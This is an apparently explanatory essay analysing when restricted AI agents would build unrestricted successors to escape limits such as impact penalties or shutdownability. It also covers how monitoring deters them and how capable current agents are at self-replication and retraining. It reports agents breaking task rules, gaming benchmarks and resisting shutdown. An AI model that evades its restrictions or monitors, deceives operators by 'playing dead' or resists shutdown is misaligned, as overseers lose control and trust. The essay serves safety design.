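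An agent inside an AI company might also try to influence a training run that the company had planned and paid for, instead of commissioning its own. Anthropic's models already help to develop their successors. The agent would then get the benefits of the most expensive route while spending little itself. Everybody could see the data centre, but only people checking the training work itself would be in a position to find the interference.

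### When the prospect of discovery deters an agent

Discovery deters an agent only if the agent expects it and would be worse off for it. The d in the building condition is the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong. In the example with loyalty at 95%, the agent won't build if it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 20%. If people would catch half of all attempts but the agent expects them to catch a tenth, it builds anyway. People may still dismantle the successor in time, but their monitoring hasn't deterred the agent. It might if the agent knew more about it.

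How much the agent loses if it is discovered matters just as much. In the example, the agent gets 0.5 if people catch the work, compared with 0.80 for doing the task itself. If people instead switched off the successor and let the agent finish the job, it would still get the full 0.80, so it would build unless it put the chance of discovery above about 80%. The threat of shutdown may not deter a shutdownable agent, although such an agent normally won't give up anything to hide its work.

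Discovery also has to come soon enough to matter to the agent. METR found that in July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first message on an earlier version of the board appeared on 12 May and one team saw some of the activity in late May, but the alert that exposed it came on 19 July.

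Those agents were not building successors, but the 68-day delay gives some idea of how long people can take to notice activity they didn't plan. A myopic agent with a ten-day cut-off would ignore a penalty that came so late. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per day would give it less than a thousandth of its full weight. People would have to find the successor within days to deter either agent.

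## How capable an agent must be before it can build a successor

A low price for building a successor matters only if the agent can do the work. The four routes require very different skills, from issuing one command to running a large research project, and researchers have measured how well AI systems do at several of them.

### Why there may be a middle band

An unskilled agent would probably fail to build a working successor, while a highly skilled one may do its task so well alone that a successor would add little. Agents of intermediate ability would then have the most reason to build one.

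One more quantity makes this visible in the building condition. Let p be the chance that the agent manages to make a working successor at all. Suppose that after a failed attempt the agent still does the task itself, that a disloyal successor is worth nothing, and that nobody is watching. The agent then builds if

p × (qS − D) > c.

In these invented cases, a loyal successor scores 0.95 and an attempt costs 0.02.

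| Agent | Score alone (D) | Chance of making a successor (p) | Chance that it is loyal (q) | Expected gain before cost | Builds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.30 | 2% | 90% | 0.011 | No |
| Middling | 0.60 | 50% | 90% | 0.128 | Yes |
| Strong | 0.90 | 95% | 95% | 0.002 | No |

The weak agent has so much to gain that it would build a successor if its chance of success exceeded 3.6%. The lower edge of the band therefore drops quickly once a route becomes easy.

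The upper limit exists only because the score has a ceiling. This applies to a satisficer whose goal is within reach, or an agent with a capped score, but not to every restricted design. The low-impact robot builds a successor to avoid its long detour, which more skill would not shorten. A shutdownable agent may want a helper that keeps working after the agent has stopped, and more skill would not meet that need either.

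Greater skill can make building a successor more attractive to a myopic agent, because a skilled agent builds faster and waits less for the benefits. The range of capability in which such agents would build successors may have a lower limit but no upper limit.

### Starting other systems and running copies

Agents can already carry out the simplest versions of the first two routes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers work with coding agents, and its counts of simultaneous agents include subagents that other agents launched. By mid-August, the research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The company permitted this work, which was mostly for ordinary jobs, but launching a subagent takes the same skill whatever the subagent is for.

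An agent that runs on a small or old model is therefore in the middle band for starting a ready-made system, because it can issue the command and would get better results from a better model. An agent that already runs on the best model available is above the band on this route, unless it wants more agents to share the work or wants to escape its own limit. An agent can also run a copy of itself on the operator's computers, but the copy is no more skilled than the original, so it helps only if the agents can divide the work or the copy doesn't inherit the original's limit.

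An agent would find it much harder to copy itself onto computers that its operator doesn't control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures this ability with a benchmark called RepliBench. The benchmark splits self-replication into 20 tests of separate skills, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that on 11 of those tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

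The 11 tests cover four stages: getting hold of a model's parameters, getting computing power, installing the model, and keeping it running. The best models did well at getting computing power and money but struggled to install the model and keep access. The tests are simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If each stage independently succeeded 60% of the time, all four would succeed about 13% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

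Copying onto outside computers was therefore below the band as of late 2025. But at 13% per attempt, an agent that could keep trying unnoticed would have about a 75% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, so the low odds protect people only if failed attempts attract attention or leave the agent worse off. The institute also tested no models released after October 2025. Success had risen by more than 55 percentage points in about two years, and these results give no sign that the rise was about to stop.

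An agent could also deliberately do badly on a test. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for models reasoning about underperforming on purpose and found none, although a few models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. It says its monitors might miss some kinds of deliberate failure.

### Retraining a model

Removing a limit that training imposed takes more training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this kind of work. It gave each agent a raw language model, which has learned only to continue text, and asked the agent to improve the model's score on a particular test. This stage of development, called post-training, turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours, one H100 chip and internet access, but no starter code or training data. Four small models and seven tests made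 28 jobs. An AI judge looked for cheating, and a flagged run got the raw model's original score.

On a weighted average of the seven tests, models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The untuned models scored 7.5%, and the versions tuned by their developers scored 51.1%. Including a few worked examples in the prompt raised the untuned models' score to 18.1%, so much of the agents' gain came from teaching a model to answer in the right format.

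The agents improved quickly from one generation to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily but to need more advanced methods to go higher. Nearly every agent used the simplest method, training the model on examples of good answers.

Later in 2026, an agent passed that mark. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, includes results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, working on Qwen3-4B, one of the four small models.

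| Test | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Programming | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Health advice | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 44.8% |

The agent closed about 79% of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's version, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure averages four models. The developers also tuned their versions to perform well across many tasks, while the agent trained a separate model for each test.

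The function-calling result needs particular care because the public training set for that test includes the test questions. In the earlier study, GPT-5.1 Codex Max mistakenly trained three of the four models on those questions, and an AI judge can miss this kind of error.

The software around a model also matters. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own agent program and 7.7% with an open-source one. *AutoTrainess* (2026) packages human experience of planning, preparing data, training and testing as reusable skills, and agents with these skills did consistently better than agents with only a command line. So if somebody publishes better tools, an agent that can't retrain a model today might be able to next month without any change to the agent itself.

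These jobs differ in two ways from what a restricted agent would need to do. The agents trained models far weaker than themselves, with up to four billion parameters, which would be of little use to them as successors. But an agent that retrains a copy of itself starts with a finished, capable model and has to change only one habit. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can quickly and cheaply strip the safeguards from open models, and the agents' most common method suits this kind of change. None of the tests required an agent to remove a limit while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

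Retraining is therefore at the lower end of the range of capability required. An agent built on an open-weight model could probably make a narrow change to a copy for under $60 a job, based on the figures for Opus 4.6. Changing how a model chooses between options is a broader task, closer to those in the tests where agents still lag.

### Designing a new system

Building a successor better than anything on the market requires research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but acknowledges that current AI cannot design its own successor. It compares AI's progress to a human career, in which a new employee fixes a specified fault, a more experienced one works out how to reach a goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

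Anthropic tried to measure that progression with an index in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the "leads" level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at that level, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where people and AI at least collaborate. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

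Anthropic based these ratings on its own internal records, including workplace messages, so the index is a company's assessment of its own product. The index also measures shares of work, and a figure of 26% does not mean that an agent could do 26% of a successor from start to finish. The figure matters more for an agent that wants to influence a training run its company is already paying for, because that agent needs to lead only the part of the work it wants to change.

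OpenAI's account is similar. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge results, and high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

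An agent building a successor in secret could not ask researchers for help. If each task had a 50% chance of needing no help, independently of the others, the agent would complete a ten-task project unaided about once in a thousand tries. The real odds may be better because researchers sometimes step in when the agent doesn't need help.

Independent researchers have found where the agents fall short. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for chips, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

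The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They spent less than half of the money, and when an AI reviewer criticised the design, they added caveats instead of changing it.

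A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent program, produced similar results. The evidence is still thin because it covers two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also point to OpenAI's July claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks, but they note that the new model's 81-page system card doesn't mention it.

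The nine research agents at Anthropic that outperformed two people were working to raise a score, while the agents in this study had to decide what would count as an answer. Designing a new system involves both kinds of work, so this route is below the band for any current agent working alone. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, money and visibility would become the main obstacles on this route.

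### Work people request and work an agent starts

Every result so far comes from work that people asked for. On Anthropic's scale, work at AL4 begins with a person's prompt, while at AL5 the AI would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and then develop, test and deploy the solution. The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of models trying to replicate without being prompted to.

Agents have broken rules during requested training work, though. In one PostTrainBench run, Kimi K2.5 had to train a base model. After its attempts produced garbage, it submitted the developer's finished version instead, which its instructions forbade. A note in its code gave the failures as the reason. In another run, Claude considered the same shortcut but dropped the idea after rereading its instructions.

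About two and a half hours into a job, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged that it must not use OpenAI's models to produce training data. About four and a half hours later, after repeated failures, it used them anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. A restriction that exists only in an agent's instructions could disappear in the same way, even if the agent never builds a successor.

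Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break rules more often, since Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags (12 in 84 runs). Their results support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags.

These agents were all trying to raise a score, and none was pursuing a goal that outlasted its job. A restricted agent would be doing the same if it built a successor to get its task done. The evidence still lacks a case in which an agent, given an ordinary task and no mention of training or other models, decides that a successor would do the task better.

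### Whether agents see the risk before they can build

An agent able to build a successor might still hold back if it recognised how much a disloyal one could harm its interests. Salib argues that agents will recognise this in time. His argument depends on the order in which an agent gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. He considers all six possible orders.

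| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's first rating of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align the result | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself | Low |
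| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib's ratings are not quite consistent. If the ability to improve arrives last, the AI already has the other two abilities and would start improving itself at once, whichever of the two came first. Yet he rates one of these orderings as low and the other as high. His later discussion is better. He argues that alignment could easily come before self-improvement only if it were the simpler problem, in which case people would probably solve it soon as well.

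He expects AIs to see the risk of self-improvement first, become able to improve themselves second and solve alignment last, because he thinks each ability requires most of what the one before it does. To see the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to do machine-learning research beyond the state of the art. And because there are many more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than with the right ones, an AI looking for a way to build an aligned system would find ways to build misaligned ones first.

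He finds the same order among people. Most can follow the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, a small number can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. When he wrote in 2024, GPT-4 could explain the risk and write some programs but was not very good at machine-learning research. He therefore predicted that progress would level off once AIs reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way."

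Later measurements support part of this order. Models could explain the risk well before any agent scored above 20% on PostTrainBench. But agents don't always act on what they can explain. GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a rule that it had stated correctly hours earlier. An agent could similarly know why disloyal successors are dangerous and still not think of it in the middle of a long job.

The order also assumes that ability grows along a single scale, so that agents solve easier problems before harder ones. Salib acknowledges that this may be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a developer's version at function calling but did far worse at creative writing, so abilities that look similar can develop at quite different times.

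A larger difficulty is that Salib means improvement beyond the best existing systems, which a restricted agent doesn't need. It needs a successor without the restriction, which may be no more capable than the agent itself. Starting a model that somebody else has trained requires no research and no understanding of goals. An agent can therefore build a successor this way before it sees any risk, which is the case in the first row of the table. Salib rates this case as only moderately dangerous because the AI pauses once it understands the risk, but a successor may already be running by then.

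It is less clear that alignment will come last. Claude Sonnet 5 came close to Anthropic's results when it trained a slightly stronger model to behave well, at a time when agents still couldn't answer an open research question. Agents may therefore learn early how to align a successor when someone can score its behaviour. Passing on a goal that the agent can't measure is more like the open-ended work in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where agents couldn't tell when they had solved a problem adequately, so Salib's order still looks right for that kind of alignment.

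The plateau Salib predicted has not appeared: Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. That doesn't refute him, because he was predicting what AIs would choose for their own ends, and these agents were doing what the company asked. He sets aside AI tools that people use to improve AI and that are unaware of their own goals, though he calls them a serious danger. It is hard to tell how much of today's work belongs in that category.

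If he is right about the order, a restricted agent that can retrain a copy but can't check the copy's goals has a good reason not to retrain it. That reason is much weaker if the agent runs a commercial model instead, because the developer has already done the alignment work.

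## What a restriction is worth if it can be evaded this way

If an agent can rent a model that a company has already aligned, fear of a disloyal successor may not deter it from evading its restrictions. A restriction that can be evaded may still be worth having, just as a bicycle lock is useful because it stops most thieves, even if it doesn't stop one with an angle grinder. Whether this is true for restricted agents depends on how often they would evade the restriction and how much harm would follow.

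### What a leaky restriction still does

An unrestricted agent can do harm without building a successor. If more computers would help it, for example, it can try to take them. A restricted agent would have to think of building a successor, get it to work, and keep people from dismantling it before it does harm. If it has an even chance of failing at each step, the harm happens one time in eight. Building a successor also takes money and time that the agent could have spent on its task.

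The case is strongest when the agent isn't capable enough to take the detour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that pursue a fixed goal about outcomes that only approximates what the designer wants. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any such goal tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. In one of their examples, an untrained humanoid robot would fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary score might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. In another, a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid would do little damage by acting at random, because it would need skill to get a change accepted.

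Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. A restriction that fails only at high capability could therefore be good enough for a weaker agent. But the limit on capability has to hold, and an agent deliberately kept weak may be able to start a much stronger model with one command. An operator who blocks outside models, downloads and payments closes this easiest route to a stronger successor, but leaves others that today's agents find difficult.

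### A leak of known size

For most restricted designs, nobody can say how likely the agent is to build a successor. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is an exception, because the design itself puts a ceiling on that chance. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor was a research fellow, outlines how it works:

1. The agent starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability. This could be how likely a person would be to take that action.
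2. It ranks the actions by expected score.
3. It keeps the best actions, up to a total base probability of q.
4. It picks one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways in which a person might do a job. With q = 0.01, the agent keeps the ten best and picks one. Each of those ten had a 1 in 1,000 chance and now has a 1 in 10 chance, so the selection has multiplied it by 100. In general, if an action has base probability e, the agent chooses it with probability at most

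e ÷ q,

as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves. If a person would build an unrestricted successor one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in ten thousand, however well building scores. If building scores too low to reach the top 1%, the chance is zero.

This ceiling avoids the problem that defeats flat bans, which is the difficulty of defining a successor. It also limits harm of any kind. According to MIRI, the expected harm from relying on a quantilizer is at most 10 times that from sampling the base distribution when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01.

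MIRI argues that a satisficer might build a maximiser because maximising is an effective way to reach a target, but a maximiser is not necessarily an effective way to pick at random from the top 1% of ordinary actions, as a quantilizer does. If handing decisions to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will avoid it. However, *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build agents that also quantilize. The quantilizer's limit applies to its decision to build a successor and doesn't restrict what the successor does afterwards.

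### Where the ceiling fails

The ceiling is useful only if e is smaller than q. Programmers now routinely start AI agents, so a base distribution copied from them would include many actions that do this. If 2% of its probability is on handing the job to an unrestricted agent, and those actions score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will hand the job over every time.

Rare actions are also hard to measure. The largest of the three data sets that Carey used had 3,835 demonstrations. If none of them showed a person building a successor, people could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 0.08%. Dividing by 0.01 gives a ceiling of 8%, which is too high to be reassuring.

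MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when they face repeated decisions. Suppose building a successor takes ten steps, and a person would take each one 10% of the time. A person would complete all ten one time in ten billion. A quantilizer that chose whole plans, with q = 0.1, would complete them at most one time in a billion. But if it chose each step separately, the upper limit on its probability of taking each step would be 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1. It could then take all ten steps every time, as long as each one scored best when it came up.

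Carey adds that a quantilizer keeps a useful guarantee only if there is a limit to how much *good* an action can do beyond its score, because large benefits can otherwise offset large harms in the average. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 1,000 units of unscored good and half do 1,000 units of unscored harm. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless, but the top 1% of actions by score might all come from the harmful half. Carey proves that if the unscored effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee. Starting another agent could well be an ordinary action with very good or very bad effects.

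### Small chances over many tasks

A leak that looks negligible on one task can matter over many. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of building an unrestricted successor on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it builds at least one in 1,000 tasks is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63.

If an agent builds an unrestricted successor in just one task out of 1,000, that may be enough to defeat the restriction's purpose. People may be unable to recall a successor that has copied itself elsewhere, and the 999 tasks that went well don't make up for that.

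The table applies this to a quantilizer. It assumes that a person would build the successor one time in a million and that the scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| q | Average score | Highest chance of building on one task | Highest chance over 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.50 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
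| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.1% | 63% |

Going from plain imitation to q = 0.1 nearly doubles the score. Lowering q further to 0.001 adds only about 5% and multiplies the ceiling for one task by 100. Designers may still be tempted to lower it, and *Embedded Agency* warns that doing so seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. The temptation would be greater if a few rare actions scored far better than the rest.

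The 63% figure depends on the risks on different tasks being independent, which is reasonable for a quantilizer because it chooses at random. For other designs, 0.1% may instead reflect people's uncertainty about whether the design has a flaw. If there is a 0.1% chance that a design always builds successors and a 99.9% chance that it never does, the risk over 1,000 tasks is still 0.1%. If the design does have the flaw, the first few tasks may reveal it.

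Monitoring also helps. If people find and dismantle nine out of ten successors in time, the chance that at least one gets through in 1,000 tasks falls from 63% to 9.5%. But to keep the total risk below 1% over a million tasks, an operator would need the chance per task to be about one in a hundred million, and no practical amount of testing could confirm a chance that low.

### The search for a gap

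These calculations treat the leak as fixed in size. For some designs it may grow, because a more capable agent considers more plans and is more likely to find one that the restriction doesn't block. Yudkowsky calls this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". The Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness.

As the AI becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. Each time the programmers penalise a plan, the AI changes it only as much as it has to. They add a penalty of 100 points for giving people heroin, so it plans to use cocaine, and then to invent a drug that isn't on the banned list. When they penalise the AI for forcibly giving anyone any psychoactive drug, it plans to build a separate machine to give people heroin, because then the AI itself would not be doing it. After they ban that, it plans to pay people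 to do it.

According to Arbital, people should expect this when three conditions hold:

- The agent searches for whatever leads to its goal.
- The world is too complicated for anyone to describe every plan similar to the banned one.
- The designers can't state exactly what they value.

In tic-tac-toe, a ban on playing in the centre leaves no loophole, because people can check all nine squares.

An impact penalty meets these conditions well. The agent maximises its task score minus a penalty, and Armstrong's robot avoids the penalty by finding a similar plan in which a different robot walks down the same corridor. Hudson's penalty for listed acts can be evaded by the same kind of search. A quantilizer is much less exposed, because it doesn't look for the best plan that its limit allows. A satisficer with an easy goal also has no reason to keep looking once it has an acceptable plan.

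Paul, commenting on the article, expected that few sensible people would build a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because such a system looks doomed from the start. The problem would then count against only one family of designs. The reply was that other designs, such as agents that act on people's approval, would probably also end up maximising something over a rich set of options once somebody worked out the details.

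*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) states the worry mathematically. It models an optimiser with adjustable power. At zero power, the optimiser picks from its starting distribution, and as power rises it increasingly favours the states that score highest on a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for human values. Some proxies are "catastrophic", meaning that expected human value falls to the lowest possible level as power grows without limit. A proxy can be catastrophic even if it meets strong guarantees, covering every state, about how well it fits human values. The result doesn't show how common such proxies are, and weak optimisation could still be safe because the result concerns the limit of unbounded power.

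Arbital suggests that agents should choose only from kinds of plan that people have approved, rather than from every conceivable plan that isn't banned. A quantilizer partly does this, since it can never choose an action that has zero probability under its base distribution.

### When the restriction is the reason to build

A restriction can not only fail to help but also give the agent a new reason to build a successor. This can leave people worse off than if they had used an ordinary agent.

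Without a penalty, the robot in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* would walk the short route itself, because building a successor would only delay it. When parts are within reach, the penalty either has no effect or, if it is heavy enough, makes the robot build a successor. The robot also has to build one it can't command, so people who still control the robot can't use it to call the successor back.

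When the robot has no parts to build a successor, a heavy penalty makes it take the long route, as the designers wanted. The same restriction is harmful where the robot has parts.

A simple comparison shows when a restriction does more harm than good. Let h be the harm that people expect from an unrestricted agent on one task, including harm through any successors it builds. Let b be the chance that the restricted agent builds an uncontrolled successor, and H the harm that this successor would do. If the restricted agent does no other harm, the restriction makes things worse when

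b × H > h.

If the uncontrolled successor would do 20 times the harm expected from an unrestricted agent, the restriction is worse than no restriction once b, the probability that the restricted agent builds the successor, exceeds 5%. For Armstrong's robot, which has parts beside it and faces a heavy penalty, b is close to 100%.

A restriction can also do harm by making people too confident. They may give a restricted agent wider access or watch it less closely, which makes building a successor easier. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines a similar danger for shutdown: whether an agent that shuts down reliably in one setting will also do so in a slightly different one. The paper proves that agents that pursue a known goal nearly as well as possible will still shut down, taking less than one step longer than the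 limit that held in the first setting. The proof excludes agents that "play dead" by going to a state that closely resembles being shut down but that they can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the setting can create such a state and make a safe agent unsafe.

An agent that shuts down after starting a successor could similarly deceive its operators. They would see that it had stopped, but its work would continue elsewhere. Gunter and colleagues note that people could count a shutdown as safe only if the agent hadn't created any remote subagents, but that this may be difficult to quantify.

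### The price in performance

A restriction may reduce performance too much to be worthwhile even if no agent evades it. Thorstad argues that research on shutdown has led to designs with a high "safety tax", meaning the performance a system loses for the sake of safety. His example is Thornley's proposal to train agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs.

In his gridworld, an agent's run lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button because it can then collect both of the coins on the grid. An agent trained according to Thornley's proposal chooses between the two lengths at random and does as well as possible within each. Thorstad points out that the agent would still choose at random however many coins it could reach in the longer run. He compares it to someone who reasons that, whether or not he ends up in jail for not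 paying his taxes, he will be richer if he doesn't pay them. That person ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores the fact that pressing the button gives it a longer run.

Suppose the short run yields 1 coin and the long run 2. Choosing evenly between them averages 1.5 coins, a loss of 25%. If the long run yields 100 coins, the average is 50.5, a loss of 49.5%. The number of coins lost has no upper limit, as Thorstad says, but the share lost is always below half with two lengths. With ten equally likely lengths and almost all the coins in the longest, the share lost could approach 90%.

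Thorstad accepts that some safeguards are worth a loss of performance, but he doubts that researchers have shown this one to be necessary. In a study he examines, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. In another team's tests, explaining to three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated shutdown avoidance.

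He also argues that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be harmful, because people seldom interrupt useful work without a reason. An agent that cares about people's preferences may then want to stop, much as his dog would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked.

Thornley's defenders could reply that the gridworld lets the agent set the length of its own run, whereas in practice an operator usually decides that. They could add that a neutral agent the operator leaves running will use the extra time as well as it can, so the loss would mostly affect tasks where the agent has to secure its own running time. Thorstad himself notes that Cullen and colleagues, who ran the training experiments, recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the word's ordinary meaning.

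Another reply is that the proposal is meant for cases where training has given the agent the wrong goal. Such an agent may not care what people prefer, so its respect for a stop request can't serve as the safeguard. Even a 2% rate of resistance would also mean that about 20 of every 1,000 shutdown requests fail. These replies are reasonable, but they would be stronger if the training worked better. In the latest experiments, the four language models still gave something up to influence their shutdown in most answers on the main test, so for now people would lose performance and get only incomplete protection.

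Restrictions don't always lower performance at the task people have in mind. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, one of which rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward instead of moving along. Agents that maximised the flawed scores did badly at all three intended tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of human players, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Restricted agents do better than maximisers mainly when the score is a poor guide to what people want.

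### When a leaky design is worth using

Adding the loss of performance, t, to the earlier comparison gives the condition for using a restricted agent:

h > b × H + t.

Suppose, in invented units, that an unrestricted agent would do 5 units of harm per task on average, that the restriction loses 1 unit of performance per task, and that an uncontrolled successor would do 10,000 units of harm. The restriction is worth using only if the chance that the restricted agent builds such a successor is below 0.04% per task. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is sure to stay below this limit if people would build one in fewer than four out of a million tasks. If operators could find and switch off any successor quickly enough to limit its harm to 50 units, any chance below 8% would be acceptable.

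Operators can influence most of these quantities. They lower b by choosing a design under which the agent gains nothing by building a successor, and by keeping it away from other models, payment methods and training hardware. Recording every program the agent starts lowers H, because people can then find a successor and switch it off. Operators should also keep the safeguards they would use for an unrestricted agent, since relaxing them would raise both b and H.

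The answer can change even if the restriction doesn't. New tools can move an agent into the middle band of capability, so operators would need to re-estimate b whenever the agent gets new tools or a stronger model. They would also need to consider how many tasks they plan to run, since a design that is acceptable for a hundred tasks may not be for a million.

A low-impact agent that controls a warehouse and has no network connection has almost no means of building a successor, so its impact penalty would probably work as intended. If the operators gave it a company credit card and access to other models, the penalty could give it a reason to use them to build an unrestricted successor. The operators might then be safer if they instead used an agent with no impact penalty and watched it closely.
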